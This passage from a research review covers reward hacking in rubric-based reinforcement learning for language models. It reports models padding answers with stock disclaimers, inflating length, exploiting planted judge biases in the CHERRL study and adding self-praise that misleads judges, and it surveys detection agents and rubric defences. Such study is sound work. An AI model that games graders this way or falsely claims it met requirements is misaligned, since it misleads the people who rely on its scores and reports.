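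Gunjal and colleagues had already run into this difficulty. Their rubrics included "pitfall" criteria for common mistakes, but a model trained without them scored 37.2 percent on HealthBench, the same as one trained with them. They suggest that the pitfalls, which a language model wrote, were not specific enough, because anticipating mistakes takes human experience. Another reason may be the template, which required each pitfall to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends." Penalizing an answer for not mentioning something is another way of demanding content.

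Longer answers also have more room for errors. In the Mahmoud study, among answers to the same question, those that satisfied more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more factual claims (0.44) and more incorrect ones (0.20). The proportion of claims that were wrong showed no such correlation. If one claim in ten is wrong, an answer with 20 claims contains two errors and an answer with 50 contains five. Length was unrelated to how well answers satisfied absence-based criteria.

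These are correlations, and the researchers do not claim to have proved that presence-based criteria caused the decline. Proving that would require training models on rubrics that differ only in their balance of the two types of criteria.

### What happened to disclaimers

Mahmoud and colleagues mention stock phrases only briefly. They write that criteria for safety content "can be satisfied by appending boilerplate disclaimers," and offer this as one plausible way to get a higher reward. They don't report how often the model did this.

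The paper's appendix reports disclaimer criteria separately. The share of these criteria that answers met rose by 34.9 percentage points, more than for any other type. Disclaimer criteria carried 8.4 percent of the weight but supplied over a fifth of the total gain. For criteria that require specific statements, and therefore medical knowledge, the share rose by only 12.5 points. This is what one would expect if training favors the criteria that are easiest to meet. The appendix's example of a disclaimer criterion requires the answer to tell the user to consult a healthcare provider before acting, which one sentence can do in reply to almost any medical question.

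The panel's average safety rating fell slightly, from 5.76 to 5.61, even though the answers had more disclaimers and the top mark required "appropriate caveats." The disclaimers may still have helped, because more incorrect claims could have canceled out their benefit.

It is also unknown how many of the disclaimers were boilerplate. The classification covers whether a criterion required a disclaimer, so a warning about a particular drug interaction would count the same as "consult your doctor." A safety disclaimer is also not quite the same as a hedge, because it is an instruction to the reader and need not express doubt about any claim. The study therefore measured a sharp rise in text that is easy to produce by formula, but did not show that the text was formulaic.

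### How doctors' rubrics treat uncertainty

HealthBench comes closer to the tradecraft standards because its criteria deal with uncertainty directly. Responding under uncertainty is one of its seven themes. *Dissecting HealthBench* reports that it contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, developed by 262 doctors with experience in 60 countries. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. An answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total points of all the positive criteria.

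Disclaimers carry even more weight here than in the rubrics that language models wrote, at 18.6 percent compared with 8.4 percent. But absence-based criteria also carry more weight here, at 22.5 percent. When Mahmoud and colleagues graded their trained model on HealthBench, the share of disclaimer criteria it met rose by 10.8 points, about as much as the share of criteria asking for lists of items.

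Longer answers score higher on this test too. *MeditronFO* (2026), a report on a family of medical models, corrects for length by subtracting 1.47 percentage points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adding the same amount for every 500 below. Training raised the score of one of these models by 10.0 points without the correction and 4.6 with it. In the Mahmoud study, the model's score rose from 21.2 to 30.8 percent while its answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. The same correction would remove about 4 points of that 9.6-point gain.

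Some HealthBench criteria reward a very general hedge. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, describe a user who demands the final cause of a headache and refuses to give more information. Their company's assistant replied that it couldn't diagnose the headache from so little, named some broad possibilities and advised seeing a professional. It earned full marks, with 5 points for appropriate hedging and 5 for recommending professional advice. That seems right for this user, who had supplied nothing specific to discuss. But a lenient judge could also give this reply full marks if the user had described the symptoms in detail.

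Other criteria require the hedge to fit the case. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025), a study of rubric-based training for medical conversations, gives the example of a user who wants a definitive statement that saffron tea treats mild depression. An answer loses 10 points for claiming that the tea works as well as antidepressants. It gains 7 for discussing the clinical trials while leaving the size of the effect uncertain, and 8 for explaining that the tea may help mood but is not a sufficient treatment on its own. On four of the fifteen criteria for this question, the original model scored −10 and the trained model +21. The trained model had learned to express doubt in a way that a patient could use. The researchers chose the example to illustrate their method's success, so it shows only that rubric-based training can have this effect, not that it usually does.

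Doctors agree more often when judging hedging criteria than when judging others. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 29,511 cases in which at least two doctors had decided whether an answer met a criterion. The doctors disagreed on 22.5 percent of all cases and 19.2 percent of those about hedging. As with the Melbourne raters, agreement doesn't show that the doctors were rewarding substance.

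Disagreement depended more on the source of the uncertainty. Doctors disagreed on 28.0 percent of cases when the user had left out relevant facts or phrased the question ambiguously, but on 13.4 percent when medical knowledge itself was unsettled, almost the same as when nothing was uncertain. Intelligence questions usually involve missing facts, such as what the fleet loaded at the ammunition pier. If the pattern carries over, reviewers will disagree most about the kind of doubt that matters most to the minister.

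A graded scale can at least show them what to look for. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) rates how an answer expresses uncertainty from 1 to 5. A generic "please consult a doctor" earns a 2. Naming the source of the uncertainty, such as a missing chest X-ray, earns a 3. To earn a 5, an answer must separate what is established from what is probable, possible or unresolved, explain the important doubts and, where relevant, propose a step that would reduce them. Assessment A would get a 2. Assessment B would get at least a 3 for naming the cloud over the pier, and could approach a 5 if its author also recommended another look when the sky clears.

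## Biases planted in a judge to see which ones training finds

In the medical experiments, Mahmoud and colleagues had to rely on three other models to estimate which points the model had not earned. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, from June 2026, researchers at Tsinghua University and two other Chinese universities avoided this problem by planting a flaw in the judge. They knew exactly how many points came from the flaw, so they could tell when reward hacking began. They named the setup CHERRL, short for Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL.

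### A clean score and a known bonus

Two judges read each answer. The first grades it against the rubric and gives a clean score from 0 to 1. The second looks for a single chosen feature and returns $b = 1$ if it is there and $b = 0$ if it is not. The model's reward is

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus, 0.5 in the main runs. An answer with a clean score of 0.5 that contains the feature therefore earns as much as a perfect answer without it.

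Extra points have the same effect on a model in training whether they come from a quirk of the judge or a badly worded criterion. In the Varenian example, the criterion "States uncertainty" was worth 3 points out of 10, so it worked like a bonus of 0.3 for a stock caveat.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on two datasets. One was VerInstruct, a collection of writing instructions with checkable requirements, and the other was HealthBench. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, served as both judges. The researchers planted four features, one per run, which made eight runs:

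- Words: "empower" and related words on VerInstruct, and closing phrases such as "feel free" on HealthBench.
- Tone: blessings and other warm closing remarks.
- Self-praise: a comment that the answer meets the user's needs.
- Format: a rigid three-part structure.

Two of the researchers also hand-graded answers from 24 randomly chosen training steps. Their scores differed from the clean judge's by an average of 0.095, so the clean score is a reasonable stand-in for quality.

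### When the model began to exploit each feature

The average gap between the reward and the clean score shows how many answers contain the feature. If 20 percent contain it, the gap is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.10. The researchers dated the onset to the first step at which both this gap and the feature's frequency among the highest-scoring answers reached set thresholds. They tried twelve combinations of thresholds, with gaps from 0.08 to 0.12 and frequencies from 15 to 30 percent, and took the most common result as the onset. The range in the table runs from the earliest result to the latest.

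| Dataset | Planted feature | Onset (training step) | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | Not exploited | | |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
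| HealthBench | Format | Not exploited | | |

In the six runs with an onset, the reward kept climbing while the clean score fell or leveled off. In the other two, the reward and the clean score stayed close together until training ended. The researchers suspect that the model rarely produced the favored features in these two runs by chance, since few writing instructions call for a blessing and few medical answers have a rigid structure.

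The onset marks only the spread of a feature, so the researchers measured the drop in quality separately. They tested the trained models on either IFBench (another test of instruction following) or HealthBench, depending on the training data.

| Training | IFBench score after VerInstruct | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Clean score only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
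| Bonus for tone | – | 43.2 |
| Bonus for format | 27.3 | – |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

On IFBench, all three models trained with a bonus did worse than the untrained model. On HealthBench, the bonuses for words and tone removed most of the benefit of training, and the bonus for self-praise left the model well below its starting point. Self-praise spread last on both datasets and did the most damage, so how early training finds a bias is a poor guide to how much harm the bias does.

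A developer could easily miss the damage, because a damaged model can score higher on a general test. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the VerInstruct model trained to praise itself scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the one trained on the clean score alone. The researchers suspect that the judge in that test also favors some of the planted habits.

### Features that already accompany good answers

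The last column of the onset table contains the researchers' explanation for the timing. The odds ratio compares how often a feature appears in good and poor answers early in training, before any exploitation:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{\text{odds that a good answer contains the feature}}{\text{odds that a poor answer contains the feature}}$$

Suppose a model writes 100 good drafts and 100 poor drafts about the Varenian fleet. A caveat appears in 40 of the good ones, so the odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. It appears in 25 of the poor ones, so the odds are 25 to 75, or 0.33. The odds ratio is 2. If the caveat appeared in 25 good drafts and 40 poor ones instead, the ratio would be 0.5.

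Training makes good answers more likely, along with whatever usually comes with them. At an odds ratio of 2, the model would write more caveats even without a bonus, so the bonus could apply more often. At 0.5, the clean score would make caveats less common, which would counteract the bonus.

The researchers calculated the ratio over the first 60 training steps and counted an answer as good if its clean score was above 0.5. On both datasets, a higher ratio always went with an earlier onset. If the order were random, this would happen on both datasets one time in 36.

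The pattern is less secure than it sounds. Four of the six ratios are between 0.86 and 1.09, where 1 means no association. The ratio for format on VerInstruct changes from 0.86 to 1.01 if one counts only the first 30 steps. The researchers also repeated two of the settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, but their figures don't support their conclusion that the relationship held. With a bonus of 0.3, format on VerInstruct had the higher ratio (0.88, against 0.79 for words on HealthBench) but took much longer to spread (316 steps, against 133). The same reversal occurred with a bonus of 1.0. The two settings come from different datasets, so the pattern could still hold within each dataset, but these results don't support a general rule.

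### How common the feature is to begin with

An odds ratio also doesn't reflect how common a caveat is. A caveat that appears in 4 of 100 good drafts and 2 of 100 poor ones has an odds ratio of about 2, and so does one that appears in 40 of 100 good drafts and 25 of 100 poor ones. But the model would get the bonus by chance far less often with the rarer caveat.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which tricks a model would come to exploit by multiplying the share of its answers that contain a trick by the rate at which the judge wrongly accepts it. If 2 percent of the 256 answers in a training step contain the trick and the judge accepts 60 percent of those, the model collects about three undeserved rewards per step. To test this, they taught a small model 14 known tricks for fooling judges in mathematics, such as answering only "Thought process:", and made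 some tricks more common than others. In the main experiment, the model came to exploit a trick in 12 runs, and the first one it exploited always had the highest product. The acceptance rate alone identified that trick in only 6 of those runs.

Every feature in CHERRL earned the same bonus, so on this account the most common feature should have spread first. CHERRL did not test frequency against the odds ratio, and either could explain the order in which the features spread.

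Frequency may also explain the two CHERRL runs without an onset. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) had a very small model write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one word. "Midnight" started in 1.56 percent of stories and reached half of them in 18 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31 percent and took 45 steps to reach half. "Tuesday" started at 0.16 percent and had reached 47.7 percent, still rising, when the run ended at step 100. The rarer words spread more slowly but still spread, so the two CHERRL runs may have been too short.

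The onset also depends on chance. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 training runs on programming problems and found that the onset varied considerably even between runs with identical settings. When it used five runs to predict the median onset of five others with the same settings, the prediction was off by about 24 percent on average. CHERRL gives only one onset for each setting at the standard bonus, so the gap between 68 and 91 steps could be chance, though the gap between about 100 and about 470 is harder to explain that way.

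### Why some features spread faster than others

Once training had found a feature, its frequency usually rose by at least 40 percent within 100 steps. Format on VerInstruct was the exception. To find out why, the researchers explicitly prompted the untrained Qwen3-4B to produce each feature and had the biased judge check 300 attempts.

| Feature | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Words | 100% |
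| Tone | 98.7% |
| Self-praise | 95% |
| Format | 66% |

The bonus can only reinforce a feature that the model produces. A model can add "feel free to ask" to any answer, but a three-part structure requires it to plan the whole text, and this model failed to produce one a third of the time even with explicit instructions.

A larger bonus made the bias appear earlier but did little to speed its spread. The format took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 percent of answers whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. The required words on HealthBench went from 20 to 60 percent in 18 to 29 steps, and raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved their onset from step 133 to step 70.

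This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin because only one of the four features was hard to produce. How easily the model can produce a feature affects how fast it spreads more than when training finds it. The model could praise itself on request 95 percent of the time, yet it took more than 450 steps to start exploiting the bonus for self-praise.

### What this suggests about hedges

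Nobody has planted a bias toward hedges in this way, so any application to intelligence analysis is an inference. The finding about speed is the easiest to apply. A stock caveat is about as easy to write as "feel free to ask," while Analyst B's doubt about the ammunition pier is closer in difficulty to the rigid format. If one criterion rewards both equally, the stock caveat should spread faster.

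How early training would find hedges is harder to predict. Good human forecasters express more doubt. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) studied forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence and found that the best forecasters did more to weigh opposing views in their written reasoning. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) compared the 500 most accurate and 500 least accurate forecasters on a public website and found that the accurate ones wrote a larger share of uncertain statements. If a model's drafts followed the same pattern, hedges would have an odds ratio above 1 and training would find them early.

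But training compares drafts by the same writer, and the evidence on such comparisons points the other way. Zong and colleagues adjusted for each financial analyst's usual error and found that more accurate forecasts contained fewer uncertain statements. They suggest that skilled people hedge more in general, but each person hedges less when right. Language models may be similar. In *Wrong with Confidence*, their hedged answers were wrong more often than their unhedged ones. The figures work out to an odds ratio of about 0.38 for being right when hedging, lower than any in CHERRL.

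A model might take a long time to discover a bonus for hedging if the odds-ratio account is right, but it should find the bonus quickly if the frequency account is right, because models already hedge fairly often without prompting. These opposite predictions are a good reason to run the experiment.

### An experiment with planted hedges

The experiment could use invented intelligence problems with known solutions, like those in Melbourne, but would need many more. The clean judge would grade each assessment's conclusion and its use of the evidence. The judge's rubric should have no criterion about uncertainty, because hedges would then raise the clean score and inflate their own odds ratios.

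A second judge would add a bonus of 0.3, the weight of "States uncertainty" in the Varenian rubric. What earns the bonus would differ between groups of runs:

1. a stock caveat;
2. a specific doubt, like Analyst B's;
3. any statement of uncertainty, whether stock or specific;
4. an irrelevant word, for comparison;
5. nothing.

The third group matters most because its bonus works like a real presence-based criterion. If that group fills its assessments with stock caveats while the second group learns to name specific doubts, the wording of the criterion is the cause. If the third group also learns to name specific doubts, the worry about formulaic hedges is exaggerated, at least for that model. If even the second group doesn't learn to name them, the model probably lacks the skill, and rewording the criterion would not be enough. Experienced analysts could sort the hedges into stock caveats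 and specific doubts without knowing which run they came from.

Before training, the researchers would measure how often the model writes each kind of hedge, that hedge's odds ratio, and how reliably the model can produce it on request. They would then record which bonus they expect the model to exploit first. Lyu and colleagues recorded such predictions for ten runs and were right in nine.

To separate the effects of frequency and the odds ratio, the researchers could first train the model on example assessments, varying how many contain caveats and whether the caveats appear mostly in the good examples or the poor ones. Each combination would need several runs because the onset varies so much by chance. Deng and colleagues used ten runs.

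The problems should also vary in difficulty. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, the model exploited tricks only on hard problems, where honest answers seldom earned a reward. Those tricks replaced the answer, but a hedge can be added to a good answer, as could the secret word in Prime Intellect's experiments. In a version with explicit writing requirements, the word appeared in half of the answers after 47 steps when the task was so easy that the model always succeeded, and after 77 steps when the task was moderately hard. Easy problems may therefore do nothing to prevent hedging.

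A small version of this experiment would be cheap. One of Prime Intellect's runs took half an hour and cost 64 cents, though the small model it trained would struggle with intelligence analysis problems. The CHERRL training runs took about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors.

### Finding the onset from training logs

A developer who has not planted the flaw sees only the total reward, so the CHERRL researchers also built an AI agent to search ordinary training logs for when the model began exploiting the flaw. The agent could read the prompts, answers, rubrics and rewards from every step, but not the clean score or the bonus. It could also count phrases, run its own calculations and keep notes on its hypotheses. In successful searches, it compared answers from early and late in training, identified a feature that had become common, and narrowed down when that feature had spread.

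The researchers compared this agent with Claude Code, a general coding assistant that could also explore the logs, and with a simple monitor that read a few answers from each of 16 evenly spaced steps. The table shows the total errors across the six runs in which the model exploited the bonus.

| Method | Total distance from the onsets (steps) | Total distance outside the ranges (steps) | Runs missed |
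|---|---|---|---|
| Detection agent with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 |
| Simple monitor with Qwen3.5-plus | 217 in three runs | 172 in three runs | 3 |

The agent was off by an average of 20 steps and cost about five cents per run. Most of its error came from the format bias on VerInstruct, where it chose step 383 instead of 301. Step 383 is still within the range because the format spread so gradually. The agent was less reliable at naming the problem. In the HealthBench run that rewarded closing phrases, it gave "length inflation" as the cause, although its evidence included the phrase "feel free."

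All six logs contained reward hacking, so the test can't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The two runs without an onset could have been used for a first check. False alarms would be a particular problem with hedges. In CHERRL, any rise in the planted feature was suspect by design, but a model learning to write better assessments should also express more doubt. To distinguish that from reward hacking, the agent would have to check whether each new caveat fits its case rather than just count phrases.

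## Changing the rubric so that a stock caveat earns nothing

Stock caveats spread because the rubric rewards them, and finding the step at which they spread doesn't change that. Several groups of researchers have tried to change the rubric or how its points are converted into a reward. Some methods keep the model from relying on any one criterion. Others fix weak criteria, add missing ones, or stop easy points from offsetting a serious fault. None of these methods targets stock caveats specifically, so whether Assessment A would lose its points has to be inferred.

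### Hiding some of the criteria at each step

A criterion that earns the same points at every training step gives the model a fixed target. Shan and Shao describe reward hacking as overfitting to a single fixed version of the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore varies the rubric by hiding a random share of the criteria at each step, always leaving at least three. The judge grades all 16 answers to a question on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. The change takes one line of code and no extra calls to the judge.

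They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, used full rubrics to grade answers to separate test questions. Without dropout, the largest model's medical score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2 percent near step 240 and then fell, while its score from the training judge kept rising to 72 percent. The table shows the stronger judge's average scores over steps 400 to 600, by the share of criteria hidden.

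| Model size (parameters) | Medicine, none | Medicine, 30% | Medicine, 50% | Science, none | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. The largest model's science score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria hidden, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. With 60 percent of the criteria hidden, the medical score ended slightly lower than with no dropout.

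Nearly all of these figures come from single runs, and the medical gains are small enough that variation between runs could account for them. The researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter model twice on medicine with half the criteria hidden. The first run, shown in the table, scored 26.2, while the second scored 23.1, no better than training without dropout. The science gains are larger and appear at all three model sizes.

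The result most relevant to hedging concerns the science criteria labeled "limitation." With half the criteria hidden, the largest model met 64.8 percent of the limitation criteria, up from 52.4 percent, according to the stronger judge. The 4-billion-parameter model showed no gain.

Assessment A would keep its points under dropout. Hiding a share $f$ of the criteria multiplies each answer's average lead over its rivals by $1-f$, and the training algorithm's rescaling then cancels that factor. The only remaining effect is noise, which is greatest for answers whose lead depends on one heavily weighted criterion. On the four-item Varenian rubric, dropout could hide only one criterion at a time. Assessment A would score 1.0 whichever criterion it hid, while Assessment B would score 1.0 if it hid the source note and 0.71 or 0.75 otherwise.

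A rubric may also include the same requirement twice in different words. If it has two criteria about uncertainty and the method hides each with probability one half, both disappear only a quarter of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore tried grouping criteria with similar wording and hiding each group as a unit. This scored higher than ordinary dropout in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. However, the largest gain depends on comparing with the weaker of the two medical runs that used ordinary dropout, and the stronger one beat both runs that used grouping.

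### Attacking the rubric before training

Assessment A gets full marks and tells the minister almost nothing, so it exposes a weakness in the rubric. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, use language models to write such answers on purpose and repair the rubric before training begins. Their method, RubricArmor, works in rounds:

1. An attacker writes an answer that should pass every criterion but fail the task, and describes what is wrong with it.
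2. The judge grades the answer. The attack continues only if the answer gets full marks.
3. A second judge, which does not see the rubric, decides whether the fault is real and serious.
4. A repair model revises the criteria, and the first judge grades the same answer again.
5. If the answer now loses points, a reviewer checks that the new criteria catch the fault without excluding good answers.

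The process ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted repair. The researchers tested the rubrics on nine collections of paired answers, where one answer in each pair was known to be better. They measured how often the better answer scored higher, counting each tie as half.

| How the rubric was made | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A model writes it directly | 70.1% |
| A model imagines faults and repairs them, without writing an answer | 71.7% |
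| A model repairs it using ordinary answers that pass | 72.8% |
| Best earlier method | 74.0% |
| RubricArmor | 77.1% |

On one set of tests, accuracy improved while the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so the gain did not come from longer rubrics.

The researchers then trained three small models on 2,000 real user requests. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures, including every measure that corrected for length or style. The researchers call this indirect evidence of less reward hacking. A direct test would compare the reward with a stronger judge's score throughout training, as Yang, Guo and colleagues did.

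Whether the Varenian rubric gets fixed depends largely on the second judge. If it identifies "information is incomplete" as useless to the minister, that is a good reason for the repair model to rewrite "States uncertainty." But Bharadwaj and colleagues found that language-model judges prefer vague answers more often than people do. Such a judge might find no serious fault in Assessment A, and the rubric would stay as it was.

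### Adding criteria while the model trains

Some faults appear only after training has changed the model. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) add criteria for these faults as they arise. At each step, a language model compares eight pairs of answers to a question. Each pair has one answer from the current model and one from an earlier version. The language model looks for differences that the rubric misses, including signs of gaming, and turns them into new criteria. It then merges duplicates and adds the resulting criteria to a rubric written by people.

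In their example, a question asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and a criterion requires the answer to mention limewater turning milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility still gets full marks. The fault is easy to see when that answer is compared with one that leaves the remark out.

They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and tested it on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares its answers to everyday requests with a reference model's. The table shows how often Qwen's answers won, before and after correcting for length.

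| Rubric used in training | Win rate | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Written by people | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| The same, plus fixed general criteria | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| The same, plus new criteria from comparison with the original model | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| The same, plus new criteria from comparison with the previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% |

New criteria raised the win rate by up to 8.6 points, but by at most 3.5 after correcting for length. The human-written rubric brought no gain after the same correction.

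About 5 percent of the new criteria concerned the handling of uncertainty, unusual cases and errors. A broadly worded criterion, such as "handles uncertainty explicitly," would still reward a stock caveat, so the new criteria also need to be specific.

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) made their criteria more specific by basing them on documents. They trained a model to search the web and write long reports with citations, which is fairly close to an intelligence analyst's job. Before training, a language model used web search results to write a rubric for each question, and these criteria applied throughout training. As training went on, the language model also read each new batch of reports, along with the searches behind them, and added criteria that rewarded strengths or penalized faults.

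A criterion can specify content, such as "mentions benchmarks A and B," or only name a topic, such as "discusses benchmarks." A model can meet the second kind with a superficial mention or an invented fact. Only 22 percent of criteria written without a search were specific, compared with 56 percent of those written from search results.

In a test of fixed rubrics, 500 steps of training with one general rubric barely changed the model's average score across four benchmarks, from 54.7 to 54.8. Question-specific criteria written without a search raised it to 55.6, and search-based criteria raised it to 56.7. In a separate, longer comparison, adding criteria during training raised scores by up to 2 more points.

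In a small demonstration, a model was trained on a single request for a survey paper, with one criterion about citing the first paper in the field. Some of the model's answers turned into Python code, which the initial rubric did not forbid. The evolving rubric soon included a penalty for irrelevant code, and code became less common.

To limit the number of added criteria, the system deletes any on which all the reports score the same and keeps those on which scores vary most. If "States uncertainty" were an added criterion, the system would be most likely to keep it while about half the drafts had a caveat, because scores would vary most then. The system would delete it once every draft had a caveat, but by then the model would have learned to add caveats, and deleting the criterion would not penalize them.

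Yang, Guo and colleagues tested a related idea, which was to give more weight to criteria on which answers differ. The medical score was 27.0, below the 28.2 from ordinary training. DR Tulu can offset this risk by adding a penalty for empty caveats, if the model that writes the criteria detects them. Shan and Shao warn that when a rubric and a model change together, the criteria may drift from their original purpose.

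### Following a citation to its source

DR Tulu treats source notes much more strictly than the criterion "Contains a source note." Its reports attach citations to individual claims, and each citation points to a passage that the model retrieved. The judge reads that passage and gives each claim $c$ two marks. Support, $r(c)$, is 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on whether the passage supports the claim fully, partly or not at all. Relevance, $p(c)$, is 1 or 0. The two combine as

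$$f(c) = \frac{2\,r(c)\,p(c)}{r(c)+p(c)}$$

with $f(c)=0$ if both are zero. A claim that needs a citation but has none gets 0, and one that needs none gets 1. The citation reward is

$$0.6 \times (\text{average of } f) + 0.4 \times (\text{share of citations that point to a real passage})$$

Suppose a report makes two claims that need support, one with a sound citation and one with none. The average of $f$ is 0.5 and the only citation is real, so the reward is 0.3 + 0.4, or 0.7. Assessment A's "several sources of varying reliability" points to no passage and would earn nothing. Citations to real passages that support none of the claims would still earn 0.4, so a report could get some credit for appearance.

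The benefit of this reward is uncertain. When Shao and colleagues continued one training run with and without it, the results were similar. They also warn that a model could copy passages word for word to make its citations look accurate.

The check also covers only whether a passage supports a claim, not whether the passage is true. A report on Iraq's mobile weapons facilities that cited Curveball's statements would have earned full marks. To address this, the rubric must include a criterion on the weakness of the source.

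### Penalties and vetoes for known tricks

Developers can write a criterion against a trick they already know about. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. Early in their experiments, the model began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed," which misled the judge. Rezaei and colleagues report that Huang and colleagues (2025) found similar self-praise in their work on "rubric anchors."

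He et al. trained a better judge and added two criteria to every rubric. One requires an answer to be free of odd additions such as long self-evaluations, and the other requires its last sentence to be complete. They report that these criteria solved the problem, but they support this with examples rather than counts.

The penalty also has to be large enough, because when a rubric adds up points, a model can lose the points for self-praise and make them up elsewhere. He et al. instead gave a reward of 1 if an answer met every criterion and 0 otherwise. This raised the model's average score from 51.4 to 58.1, compared with 53.6 when the reward was the share of criteria met. Their test also counts an answer only if it meets every criterion, which favors the stricter reward. Even so, the share-based reward did better on instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, by 64.4 to 56.4.

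All-or-nothing grading resembles the minimum marks that van Gelder discusses, but it would be harsh on an intelligence assessment. Assessment B would earn nothing because it lacks a source note. A veto is narrower, because only certain faults cancel the other points. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the ordinary reward $R$ by the results of its criteria against reward hacking:

$$R_{\text{veto}} = R \times s_1 \times s_2 \times \cdots \times s_n$$

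Each $s$ is 1 if the answer avoids the trick and 0 if it doesn't. CARE's creators credit Huang and colleagues with an earlier reward of this kind. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) applies a similar veto to image generation. Using a known trick cancels a positive preference score, but avoiding it earns nothing, so a blank page would gain no points this way.

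A veto on stock caveats would reduce Assessment A's reward to zero. But used alone, it would teach the model to leave out uncertainty altogether, since an assessment with no caveats can't trigger it. The judge's mistakes would also have a larger effect. If a judge wrongly flags one good assessment in ten, a veto lowers the average reward for good assessments by 10 percent, while a criterion worth 2 points out of 10 lowers it by at most 0.2 points.

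Another defense is to require the judge to quote its evidence. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model in training increasingly wrote that it had met the rubric even when it had left out the requested explanation. By step 600, all eight answers had full marks on 41.2 percent of the prompts, so the rubric could no longer distinguish between them. The researchers therefore regraded suspicious answers with a judge that had to quote the text supporting each mark. This would not lower Assessment A's score under the original rubric, because the judge could quote "this judgment carries some uncertainty" as support for "States uncertainty," but it would help once the criterion requires something specific.

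### Three rewritten criteria

The example criteria below are for the Varenian case. They keep the original rubric's weights but require each caveat, alternative and source note to give the reader useful information.

| Original criterion | Rewritten criterion | Weight | Assessment A | Assessment B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States uncertainty | Names a gap in the evidence and explains how filling it could change the judgment | 3 | 0 | 3 |
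| Gives an alternative | Gives another explanation and identifies evidence that would favor it | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Contains a source note | Names a weakness in a source and the claim that depends on that source | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes a clear judgment | Unchanged | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 10 | 2 | 8 |

Assessment A falls from 1.0 to 0.2. It mentions incomplete information but names no particular gap, and it offers "routine activity" without saying how the minister could recognize it.

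Assessment B stays at 0.8. Analyst B identifies the ammunition pier as a gap and the storm as an alternative explanation, which an absence of ammunition or a return by Saturday would support. The assessment still fails on sources because Analyst B never identifies them, although a generous judge might infer from the mention of cloud that the information came from satellite images. Analyst B could earn the last 2 points by writing: "We identified the supply ships from one blurred satellite image. If we are wrong about them, the fleet may not be able to stay at sea for weeks."

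Each new criterion has two parts, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges often give credit for meeting only one. RubricArmor avoids this by making every criterion test a single requirement. But splitting the first criterion here would again give an analyst credit for naming a gap that makes no difference. It seems better to keep the parts together and make the judge quote the words that satisfy each one.

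### The swap test

A determined writer could still meet the new wording with a formula, such as "We have limited insight into the intentions of Varenia's leaders. If they do not plan a blockade, our judgment would change." This names a gap and explains its effect, but the minister learns nothing from it.

A swap test, also offered as an illustration, could catch such sentences:

1. Copy the caveat into a finished assessment of an unrelated subject.
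2. Change the names, places, dates and predicted event to suit the new subject.
3. Have a judge or reviewer decide whether the caveat would be true and relevant there.
4. Repeat this with several other assessments. If the caveat usually fits, give it no credit.

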